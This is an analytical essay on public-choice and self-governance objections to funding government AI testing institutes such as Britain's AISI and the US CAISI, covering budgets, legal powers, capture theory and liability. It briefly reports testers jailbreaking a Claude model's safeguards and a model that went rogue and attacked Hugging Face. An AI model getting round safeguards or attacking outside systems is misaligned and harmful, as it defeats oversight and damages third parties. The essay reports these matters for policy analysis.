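# Public-choice and industry self-governance objections to funding government AI expertise

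## What is being funded, and what the objection says

An AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed a few months later. By late 2026, ten countries besides Britain had similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). A government that funds one is buying state AI expertise, meaning the technical staff, computing resources and model access that let it test and understand AI systems itself. It needs all three. New York State launched a testing programme in November 2026 with more than 80 scientists and the computers of a $500 million public-private partnership, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*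 reports that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. That excludes unreleased models.

Most critics of this spending accept that AI can do harm. They argue that unless AI systems develop harmful aims of their own, the harms will be of a familiar kind that competition, lawsuits and self-governance (the rules, tests and commitments that firms set for themselves, individually or through an industry body) can handle. Many also draw on public choice, the economic study of politics, which assumes that officials, voters and firms follow their own interests. They warn that a state institute will eventually serve somebody other than the public.

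### Four activities under one name

People who argue about AI institutes often have different activities in mind, and the objections hit some of these much harder than others.

Testing means running a model through tasks to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold, though nobody is required to act on the results. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes testing as central to the early institutes' work. It reports that UK staff have examined whether a model could help with cyberattacks, provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out sequences of actions by itself, and whether users can get around its safeguards. If a developer grants access early enough, an institute can test a model before its public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. The US institute published one such evaluation, of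 an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the testers got past the model's built-in safeguards using "jailbreaks", prompting tricks that were already public.

Advising means taking findings to the people who decide. In late 2026 the UK institute briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, by letter on the growing risks of AI, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. This second task, standard-setting, means writing down how developers ought to test, secure or document their models. The US institute's draft guidelines on misuse, for instance, cover how to define risk thresholds and protect a model against theft. Firms may ignore a voluntary standard,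 but once customers or courts come to expect them to follow it, it is harder to ignore than a test report.

Neither the UK nor the US institute can block a release, meaning forbid or delay it. When the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026, it used the Commerce Department's power over exports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department's AI testers were only peripherally involved.

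The objection that an institute duplicates others' work applies mainly to testing. Regulatory capture, the steering of a public body towards private interests and against the public interest, is a more serious concern for advice and standards, because these shape what governments ask of every firm, including the rivals of whichever firm influences the institute. One form of it, information capture, affects even a small testing team. It arises because a public body depends on the regulated firms for what it knows, and testers without legal powers see only the models that developers choose to show them. Politicized gatekeeping, the use of control over market access to reward or punish firms for political reasons, is not possible for an institute that only tests, because it has no such control.

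Critics reply that testing can grow into a requirement for approval before release. They call this mission creep, the growth of a body's tasks or powers beyond those its founders gave it, and US policy in 2026 gives them some support. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury and two security agencies, one of them the National Security Agency (NSA), to devise classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. Developers may then give the government early access to the most capable models for up to 30 days, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that this is voluntary. Some officials had earlier likened the scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, but Tech Policy Press reports that the final text expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another law firm, Ropes &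 Gray (2026), still listed a government-managed review window before release among the things the order creates.

By November two members of Congress had introduced a bill that would make review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that their American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a model. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its own deadline. The bill is weaker evidence of creep than it looks, because it has only gone to committee and would give the power to the NSA, which is not an AI institute. A committee of British MPs wants to separate the two jobs by statute. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a scheme in which the UK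 institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and a new regulator would do any blocking.

### Money, staff and legal powers

The British body began as a taskforce in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in early 2025. The American one is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI is the most convenient label for all three. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put its staff at around a dozen, compared with dozens of researchers in London, and in mid-2026 Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Neither government can match private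 salaries.

Published comparisons of the budgets disagree, mostly because they count different things. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* counts only the regular allocation from Congress, which gives CAISI 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about 15 million dollars and AISI's at almost six times as much. Its CAISI total includes half of a 10-million-dollar loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years. Mint's *AI oversight* reports an annual AISI budget of about £66 million, or roughly 89 million dollars at the exchange rate that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October 2026. That is 5.9 times Transformer's CAISI total and nearly nine times the congressional allocation alone. Associated Press evidently started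 from a somewhat lower British figure, or rounded.

Both sums may soon be out of date. The UK Budget of October 2026 added £120 million for AISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. By late November, House Republicans hoped to pass a version before the new Congress met that would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The American dispute is therefore more about a tenfold increase than about the existing $10 million.

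Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI have few legal powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public testers and the company disagree about safety. AISI can also lose access for reasons outside its control. The White House temporarily barred the UK from the latest American models, and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported in October 2026 that the ban had been reversed. Transformer notes that nobody in the US federal government or at the leading AI firms has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

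A new clause in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could change this, though commentators disagree about how much. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident resulting from a loss of control over an AI agent (a system that takes many steps without human prompting).

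### Supposing that alignment is easy

The easy-alignment condition is the assumption that AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, so that the remaining harms come from misuse, defects and bad incentives. Governments made a similar distinction in the declaration they signed at the Bletchley summit in 2023. They attributed the dangers of the most capable models to intentional misuse and to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", which the easy-alignment condition excludes.

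There is evidence against the critics' assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the fairest way to assess an argument that rests on this assumption is to grant it and ask whether the critics' conclusion follows.

A model with no aims of its own can still cause quite a lot of harm. Criminals can misuse it, because a user may want malicious code that the developer wants the model to refuse to write. The only protection is the safeguards its maker has built, and the 2024 test of Claude shows how those can fail. Makers also differ in how hard they try to prevent misuse. Brookings cites a finding by the security firm Enkrypt AI that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and other harmful material.

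An agent that pursues only the task its user gave it, such as booking a flight, can still make mistakes in carrying it out. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older evaluation methods check only whether the flight was booked correctly at the end, so they miss serious mistakes in earlier steps. Poor security is also a risk, because a thief who steals a well-behaved model can use it for his own purposes.

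AI can also harm people who never dealt with the developer. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Miller recalls that a cyberattack shut the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month and that the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the company and its suppliers going. Suppose that a criminal had used an AI model for such an attack. The suppliers would have had no contract with the model's developer and no say in how carefully it tested the model. The criminal, if caught, would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award, so liability would not deter him enough. The same might be true of a small developer.

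The condition therefore does not settle the argument in the critics' favour, and some of their opponents gladly accept it. Brookings dismisses human extinction from runaway AI as a speculative distraction, and in the same article urges Congress to make the US institute permanent, citing only misuse and weak commercial incentives.

### The argument in four steps

Put at full strength, the objection runs as follows.

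1. Once alignment is easy, markets, liability law and developers' own tests deal adequately with the harms that remain.
2. A state institute adds little to them.
3. Such an institute tends towards mission creep, capture or politicized gatekeeping.
4. So the money spent on it does more harm than good.

The claim about markets (1) and the claim about political failure (3) are independent. One person may think that competition and the courts handle AI well but that a small testing office is a harmless waste of money, while another may think that markets fail badly and that the state would too. Only the claim about markets depends on alignment being easy, since officials and lobbyists have the same motives whether or not AI systems have aims of their own.

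An institute could still be useful even if markets are adequate, because markets work better when buyers can compare products, and a public tester can help them do so. Brookings cites as a precedent the US standards agency that houses CAISI, which since 2017 has evaluated facial-recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by accuracy across sex, age and racial background. But an institute without access or influence might add little even where markets work badly.

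The conclusion that the spending does more harm than good depends most on political failure. A useless institute would waste only its budget, and 10 million dollars a year is little for a national government. To do net harm, the institute would have to make something worse, for example by favouring large firms or giving official approval to models that do not deserve it.

Few people defend all four steps. Free-market critics accept the claim about markets and worry chiefly about creep and gatekeeping. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expressed some of this outlook in June 2025, when he renamed the US institute and complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but he kept the institute (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Other critics worry about capture because they fear corporate influence.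 Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objected that the renamed body would serve as industry's "primary point of contact", whereas its predecessor had at least promised to work with academics and civil society. Her objection is hard to read as support for the view that markets suffice.

Supporters of state capacity want a government that can check technical claims for itself. Several of them favour light regulation, including Obernolte and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology director, who told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". OpenAI has also pressed US policymakers to give CAISI more money, and the British trade body techUK welcomed the extra £120 million for AISI, which it said it had requested (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). Such requests could reflect capture, as critics will argue, or the quality of the testers'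 work, as supporters will.

Each step needs different evidence. Judging whether markets suffice requires knowing whether courts make AI developers pay damages, whether developers keep their promises about testing, and how other industries fared when customers and insurers policed them. The British MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. This weakens the claim that markets suffice but does not refute it, because a company may still set itself a strict threshold.

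An institute adds something only if its staff find faults that the developer and its hired evaluators missed. Whether it does matters more now that the companies themselves promote outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked Associated Press what role government testing would then play. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing. Associated Press adds that AI companies can limit private evaluators' access or do without them.

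AI institutes have existed for only three years, which is too short a time for political failure to show, so much of the evidence has to come from the histories of older technical agencies. The comparison is imperfect because many of those agencies had the power to license or forbid, which AI institutes lack. The final balance also depends on what else the money could fund. The main alternative is the independent verification organization, a private auditor that checks AI developers under a state licence or designation. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would require leading developers to engage one, though not to follow its recommendations, and would have CAISI license and oversee these auditors.

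## What public choice theory predicts about a state institute

The prediction that a state institute will go wrong comes largely from five works of economics published between 1965 and 1983. None is about AI, and most deal with agencies that set prices, grant licences or ban products. Whether their arguments apply to a testing office depends on how much each one assumes an agency has those powers.

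### Why small groups get their way

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. If a campaign succeeds, everybody in the group benefits, including those who did nothing for it, so each member does best by leaving the work to others. In a group of millions, nearly everybody does this. A handful of firms can escape the problem because each has enough at stake to pay for a campaign on its own.

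Suppose a new rule costs 100 million users of AI services 2 dollars each, and brings three established companies 50 million dollars each by keeping rivals out. The users lose 200 million dollars and the companies gain 150 million, so the country is 50 million dollars worse off. Yet only the companies lobby, because an hour spent writing to a representative is worth more to a user than the 2 dollars she could save. If lobbying for the rule costs 10 million dollars, any one of the companies could pay for all of it and still gain 40 million.

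Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) made this imbalance part of a general theory. He treated regulation as a good that politicians supply to industries in exchange for votes, campaign contributions and other services to a political party. He argued that the regulation of an industry is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" that industry's benefit. He also held that compact groups of producers organize better than consumers do, a view that ProMarket (2021) traces to Olson. Economists now call the result regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

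On this account, the state can offer an industry the use of its power to coerce. Stigler listed four favours an industry may want: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. He expected industries to prefer control over entry to cash, because cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it. When he wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although the freight they carried grew enormously.

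Stigler also tested the theory statistically, with mixed results. In the early 1930s the railways wanted state governments to limit the weight of trucks, their new competitors. He found looser limits in states with many farm trucks and in states where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, which fits the theory well. States with good roads also had looser limits, but that fits a concern for protecting the highways just as well as it fits the theory. His other test looked at occupational licensing, which he expected states to adopt earlier where an occupation was large and concentrated in cities. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

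Stigler's article is less clear than critics of AI regulation suggest when they cite him to argue that such regulation will favour the largest companies. In an unregulated market, he reasoned, a firm's influence depends on its share of the industry's output. Political decisions also take account of each firm's political strength, so small firms have more influence over them than they would have in the market. For example, under the American quotas on imported oil, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

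He also expected an industry not to get the regulation it wants when the people that regulation would hurt are few and well organized. The licensed occupations in his data were less often employed by businesses, which have a reason to fight licensing, and states with a lot of livestock were later to license veterinarians. The leading AI developers' customers include banks, software companies and other large firms. These firms would oppose a rule that raised the price they pay for AI, and their opposition would be much better organized than that of the 100 million users in the example.

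### Safety rules that also pay

Stigler's theory left some familiar regulations unexplained. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of electric utilities that had to charge a customer 500 miles from the grid the same rate as one next door to it, a rule that is hard to explain as a favour to the utilities. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, addressed this problem in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976).

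In Peltzman's model a politician sets a price *p* and wants as much political support as possible. Support *M* falls as the price rises, because consumers resent it, and rises with the industry's profit *π*. The politician stops raising the price when the support gained from the industry just equals the support lost among consumers:

(∂*M*/∂*π*) × (d*π*/d*p*) = −∂*M*/∂*p*

The right-hand side is positive, so profit must still be rising with the price at that point. The politician therefore sets a lower price than a monopolist would. Close to the monopoly price, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases many voters, so the politician always gains by making it. In Peltzman's model, the industry gets some of what it wants from regulation but never all of it, and consumers benefit too.

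Applied to AI, this predicts standards that give the public some real protection and incumbents some advantage. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a similar point from Peltzman's later comments on Stigler, that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it much more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 had a similar effect on small banks, many of which left the market.

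Bruce Yandle, a former federal government economist, asked who campaigns for such rules. His 1983 answer, known as "bootleggers and Baptists", has become the most popular of these theories in AI policy. The Independent Institute explains that the name comes from laws restricting the sale of alcohol. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking evil, and bootleggers gained because customers who could not buy legally came to them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* observes that people often want the protection that regulation can give them, as London's weavers did when they obtained a clause about cloth in the Magna Carta. Industry and labour ask regulators for protection from competition, technological change and losses, according to a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025). A well-designed rule can provide all of these while the public believes it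 serves only the public interest.

The coalition can survive a change of government by changing its moral argument. Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on her years in several administrations, finds that the winning "Baptist" arguments vary widely from one administration to the next. The American institute's 2025 renaming looks like an example, since "standards and innovation" replaced "safety" in the name while the testing office remained.

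Yandle's theory is easier to apply than to test. He called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Almost any safety measure helps some firm, if only the one that already complies, so a critic can nearly always find a bootlegger. The Baptist can still be right when the bootlegger gains. Large food companies may well welcome strict hygiene rules that small ones find expensive, and the rules may still prevent a lot of food poisoning. To show harm, a critic needs evidence that safety alone would not justify the rule's strictness or design.

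### Why a bureau might grow too large

William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) deals with an agency that serves its own purposes, whereas the other theories concern firms that bend an agency to theirs. Miller and Moe call it the most influential work behind the belief that bureaucracy is a root cause of overextended government. As The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) explains, the head of Niskanen's bureau wants the largest possible budget, which the legislature provides as a lump sum in return for a promised output. The legislature is quite passive in the original model, though Niskanen later gave its members interests of their own.

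Suppose an institute carries out *Q* evaluations of AI models a year. The legislature would pay at most 100*Q* − *Q*² thousand dollars for them, so each further evaluation is worth slightly less to it than the one before. Each evaluation costs 60 thousand dollars. The public does best if the institute stops when the value of one more evaluation has fallen to its cost, which happens where 100 − 2*Q* = 60, at 20 evaluations. Those 20 are worth $1.6 million and cost $1.2 million, which leaves a surplus of $400,000.

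The director wants a bigger budget than that. She can keep expanding as long as the legislature's maximum payment covers her costs, so she stops where 100*Q* − *Q*² = 60*Q*, at 40 evaluations. Her budget and costs are then both 2,400, which leaves no surplus. Nobody has been idle or dishonest about the work itself, but the fortieth evaluation cost 60 and was worth only 21.

A legislature that knew all this would order 20. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that Niskanen's legislature cannot, because only the bureau knows what each level of output costs. The bureau picks the largest output the legislature would still find worth paying for, and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

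Niskanen's result therefore depends on the legislature's ignorance and on its having to accept or reject the whole package. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, objected that the result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination against its sponsor, charging the full value of each unit. In the example, a legislature that could buy evaluations at a flat price of 60 would order 20 and keep the surplus of 400. AI institutes have some competitors whose prices a legislature could compare, including private evaluators and other countries' institutes. The comparison would be harder for classified tests on weapons or hacking, which have hardly any market.

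Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger raised a different objection in 1974. A director gains little from a large budget if she has to spend all of it on producing evaluations. She benefits more from the money left over after necessary costs, which she can use for extra staff, comfortable offices or projects of her own. With the same numbers, that remainder is largest at 20 evaluations. The institute would then be exactly the right size, but it would charge 1,600 for work that costs 1,200 and keep the other 400. Niskanen later came to prefer this version of the theory. If a legislature is worried about padded costs, it should audit the institute's accounts rather than limit its tasks, which is the remedy for needless output.

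Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials want large organizations. His *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) argues that they care more about the kind of work they do. They like small, expert teams close to the centre of power, and are happy to hand routine administration and large programmes to others. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping, and it describes the early AI institutes rather well. Researchers who took a pay cut to study advanced models are unlikely to want a career processing licence applications. Araujo and colleagues found that the institutes had benefited from being small, expert and free of complicated procedures, and that having no regulatory powers had spared them a good deal of bureaucracy.

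If Dunleavy is right, mission creep is more likely to come from politicians who give the institute new duties than from its staff. On his theory, though, staff might neglect dull but useful tests in favour of research that impresses their peers.

Niskanen's theory fits the politics of the American budget poorly. A Cato Institute article on his book emphasizes the pressure an agency creates for a larger budget once it exists. But legislators and AI companies have themselves called for more money for CAISI, which remains small. Ball (2025) suggests in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that Congress might systematically underfund even a well-designed body with support from both parties. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls are popular in both parties, but the bureau has outdated computer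 systems and has not received the money it needs.

Olson's logic explains how this can happen. Good testing benefits millions of people, but each of them too slightly to lobby for it. An institute that served only the public would therefore have few supporters in budget debates, while one that also served the AI companies would have rich and well-organized ones. The theory predicts that industry will support a larger budget whether the companies value the tests or hope to influence them.

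### From truckers to AI developers

Ball's paper is the most careful application of these ideas to AI. He asks what a regulator is likely to do given the incentives of the people in and around it, and he thinks there is a real risk that AI companies will capture it, even without corruption. Officials meet regularly with engineers who know far more than they do, and it becomes hard not to defer to them.

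But Ball is more worried about lobbying by other industries and professions. He argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors in recent decades, whereas AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies. These groups are among the most powerful in American politics, and a central AI regulator would give them a single office to lobby. They could ask it, for example, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their profession's work. Ball thinks such conflicts between consumers and professions belong in the legislature, where voters can see them, and that a supposedly technical agency would let politicians avoid them.

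This argument applies Stigler's theory with the professions as the buyers of regulation. They want protection from a substitute, which is one of his four favours, and many already have licensing boards and experienced lobbyists. The argument is strongest against an agency with authority over all uses of AI. An institute that measures whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon can do little to help a bar association protect lawyers from competition.

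The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, returns the focus to the AI companies. In its version of Yandle's theory, people who sincerely worry about AI safety are the Baptists and the established developers are the bootleggers. It stresses how competitive the market is. The technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. That pressure gives companies good reason to want rules that raise their rivals' costs. The established developers have already paid for their lobbying operations, while entrepreneurs who might enter the market later have no one to lobby for them.

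Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) also argues that AI safety rules carry several of the known risk factors for capture. These are reasons to look for capture, but Ball and R Street disagree about what one would find. Ball holds that technology companies rarely seek such barriers, while R Street explains why they might want to. R Street may have described a motive that companies seldom act on, or Ball may have underestimated them, perhaps because earlier software companies faced less competition. Theory cannot show which is right, and both could be right about different companies, since a market leader has more to gain from a barrier than a company that is catching up.

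In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson applies the same reasoning to AI legislation generally. He argues that badly designed technology laws benefit a few incumbents while everybody bears the costs, so Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would rely on the general law of negligence, contract and fraud, and let judges adapt it case by case.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* also argues that fraud and negligence are already unlawful with or without AI, and that no new administrative apparatus is needed. Governments used to lack the capacity to monitor and classify millions of people. The paper's main concern is that AI gives them that capacity cheaply and that they will want to use it once they have it, so on this view the interest group to worry about is the state itself.

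The argument is about government control of AI in general, including research funding, data centres and military systems, and it is unclear whether it counts for or against a testing office. AI experts employed by a government could help it use AI for surveillance, but they could also tell a legislature or court that a system a ministry bought does not work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute itself complains that debates about regulation ignore the government's own unchecked use of AI. A government without its own technical staff will still buy these systems, but it will have to take the seller's word for how they perform.

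### What there is to capture in a body without powers

Ball, R Street and Dickinson all direct their arguments at regulators or legislation. The British and American institutes cannot license a company or block a model, and on Stigler's theory an industry has little reason to capture an office that can provide so little of the four favours he lists. An institute's research grants or contracts would hardly be large enough to matter to a leading developer, and it cannot keep out new competitors or fix prices. It might damage a substitute by publishing a harsh evaluation of a rival's model, but customers could ignore the evaluation.

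The critics' best answer is that an institute's findings later become rules. Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as a step towards standard protocols and benchmarks, and in the European Union such standards feed directly into regulation. A company that helps to choose the tests can favour those it already does well on. Suppose a recommended set of tests costs 5 million dollars to run, and a law later makes it compulsory. That is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with revenues of 10 billion dollars, but 25 per cent for a start-up with 20 million. The requirement would create a barrier that benefits the large developer, even though the institute had never exercised any power.

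The institutes' dealings with companies are also less voluntary than they look. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government has probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because companies that refuse may face stronger measures. If so, companies already have a reason to care what the testers think.

Companies could also use an institute to avoid regulation. According to the same researchers, some observers fear that friendly voluntary cooperation will reduce the appetite for effective regulation. A developer could point to its government testing whenever a legislator proposed something stricter. This would be capture if the companies had steered the institute into providing that reassurance. This concern is almost the reverse of the complaint in R Street's article, that companies want strict rules to keep out rivals. Guidelines that suit incumbents would be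 evidence for R Street's complaint, while tests that nobody can fail would be evidence that companies were using the institute to avoid regulation.

Supporters reply that an institute is safer without regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues argue that an institute that leaves regulation to other agencies can work better with companies and concentrate on the science and on advising the regulators. Ball's discussion of trust partly supports this argument, although he is on the other side of the debate. He thinks firms will be slow to share sensitive information with an aggressive regulator, or with any office that another regulator could get it from. An institute that has to pass on whatever it learns to an enforcement agency would have the same difficulty.

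Araujo and colleagues accept that one agency with both technical staff and legal powers might write better rules, because the people who understood the models would draft them. An institute that cannot compel companies to cooperate also depends on being invited back. If it publishes an embarrassing result, the company may take longer to provide its next model. The lack of legal powers therefore removes most of what industries seek from regulators in Stigler's theory, but it leaves the institute open to information capture.

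Ball objects to a central regulator, but his list of useful safeguards includes giving models to the government before release so that it can test them for national security risks. Anyone who uses his argument against an institute limited to such tests must also argue that the institute will turn into a regulator.

### Whether expertise makes capture worse

Critics and supporters of AI institutes largely agree on what causes information capture. R Street says that lawmakers must rely on the industry's experts because AI systems are so complex, and that companies can use this advantage to define legal categories that suit them. Dickinson cites an explanation that agencies turn to the companies they regulate for guidance because they lack the expertise and resources to do without it. This would be an odd reason for a government to employ fewer experts. Unless it also stopped making decisions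 about AI, it would make them with less ability to check what companies told it.

A government would still need AI expertise if it gave up making such decisions, as a consistent opponent of regulation could propose. Governments buy AI systems, defend networks against them and prosecute people who misuse them, and judges in Dickinson's preferred system have to decide whether a developer was negligent. All of this requires somebody who can tell a reasonable precaution from an unreasonable one. Even a legislature that has decided against regulation may need advice on whether a company's alarming claim is true.

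Too much information can also overwhelm an agency. Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, called this problem information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). US agencies generally have to consider the material that outsiders submit during rulemaking. A well-funded industry can submit so much technical detail that public-interest groups drop out and officials lose sight of what matters. A small AI institute could face the same problem if a developer handed it thousands of pages of test results shortly before a release. Being able to run a few tests of their own would help its staff in a way that more documents would not.

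Hiring experts reduces the government's dependence on the companies but does not end it. People learn much of what there is to know about the most advanced models by working for the firms that build them. Many public testers could also find their next job at those firms, at a much higher salary. ProMarket lists later employment among the rewards an industry can offer politicians, and technical staff face the same temptation. Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to write something that would annoy a future employer. Rules on later employment would help, but they would also make it harder to recruit people whom the government already struggles to pay.

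Daniel Carpenter's work on the FDA gives a reason to expect more independence. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that agencies protect their reputation with several audiences, including scientists, courts, journalists and the companies they regulate. A reputation for competence gives an agency influence that its formal powers alone would not. By this reasoning, an AI institute has a great deal to lose from going easy on a developer, because it has little influence apart from its credibility. If it passed a model that criminals soon used for a serious attack, few people would trust its next report.

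Carpenter's theory also predicts that a regulator who cares about its reputation tends to be too cautious, because people notice when it approves a harmful drug but seldom notice the patients who suffered because a good one came late. Excessive caution does much less harm in an institute that cannot delay a release, since it produces alarming reports, which readers can discount. The danger would grow if politicians later gave the institute power over releases, and this is perhaps the best reason within the theory for keeping the job of reporting on AI systems separate from the job of controlling their release.

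Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguish weak capture, which reduces the public benefit of regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation at all. The argument that an institute does more harm than good, and so should be closed, requires strong capture. Most of the mechanisms in this literature establish at most weak capture, which is usually a reason to repair an institution rather than close it. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators, and wanted their rewards to have nothing to do with their services to the industry. An institute could apply that advice by giving its staff secure funding and publishing its results whether or not a developer likes them.

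### Private testers have incentives too

Ball complains that people who favour competition nearly everywhere else assume regulation must be a government monopoly. He would let several private bodies compete to certify developers. R Street makes a similar case for private governance, and expects that a provider whose assurances prove worthless will lose its credibility and then its customers. It cites insurance companies and credit-rating agencies as examples.

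Insurers and credit-rating agencies have different incentives. An insurer pays when it misjudges a risk, so it has a strong reason to judge carefully. A rating agency does not pay for its misjudgments, and it generally earns its fees from the companies whose securities it rates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the leading agencies gave their highest grades to large numbers of mortgage securities that later failed. The agencies had reputations to protect and faced competition, but an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. A private auditor of AI models would be in much the same position as the rating agencies if the developer chose and paid it.

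Public choice theory gives no reason to think that people become less self-interested when they leave government. But a private body cannot bar rivals from a market, so a company gains less by capturing it than by capturing a licensing agency. A private body can also go out of business, which rarely happens to a ministry. These are real advantages over a regulator, but much smaller ones over a public institute that also has no power to forbid anything.

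Industry bodies fit Olson's theory closely, since they consist of a few large firms that have already organized. Ball cites one of them, the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers share safety information, as an example of a trusted private intermediary. Its members may well trust it, but that does not show that it is neutral towards other companies or the public. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status may have made AI institutes less vulnerable to particular interest groups than an industry-led arrangement would be.

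Private testing also tends to end up involving the state. Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from some lawsuits over the misuse of their models. Only the state can grant that protection, and it is worth a lot of money, so the certificate becomes a favour of the kind Stigler described. Developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the government would need people who know enough about AI to notice if they did.

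## When markets and liability are enough: the theory and the first AI cases

Free-market critics expect customers, who can leave, and victims, who can sue, to provide most of the discipline on AI developers. The easy-alignment condition helps this argument by making trials of a model more reliable. A bank that wants a model to answer its customers' questions can test it on ten thousand old enquiries before signing a contract. A model without aims of its own has no reason to behave well in the trial and differently afterwards, so the bank learns roughly what it is buying.

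Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has supplied much of the theory that both sides use. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if customers know a product's risks perfectly, they pay less for a dangerous product, so its maker has the right incentive to improve it even if nobody can sue. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that customers' lawsuits are worth their cost for many widely sold products, because news of injuries spreads and sales fall. Studies of several of these products had found no measurable gain in safety from liability, while legal expenses exceeded a dollar for every dollar that victims received. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* also argues for a selective role for product liability, because market forces already encourage safety. Polinsky and Shavell's argument could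 extend to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, which is also a widely sold product.

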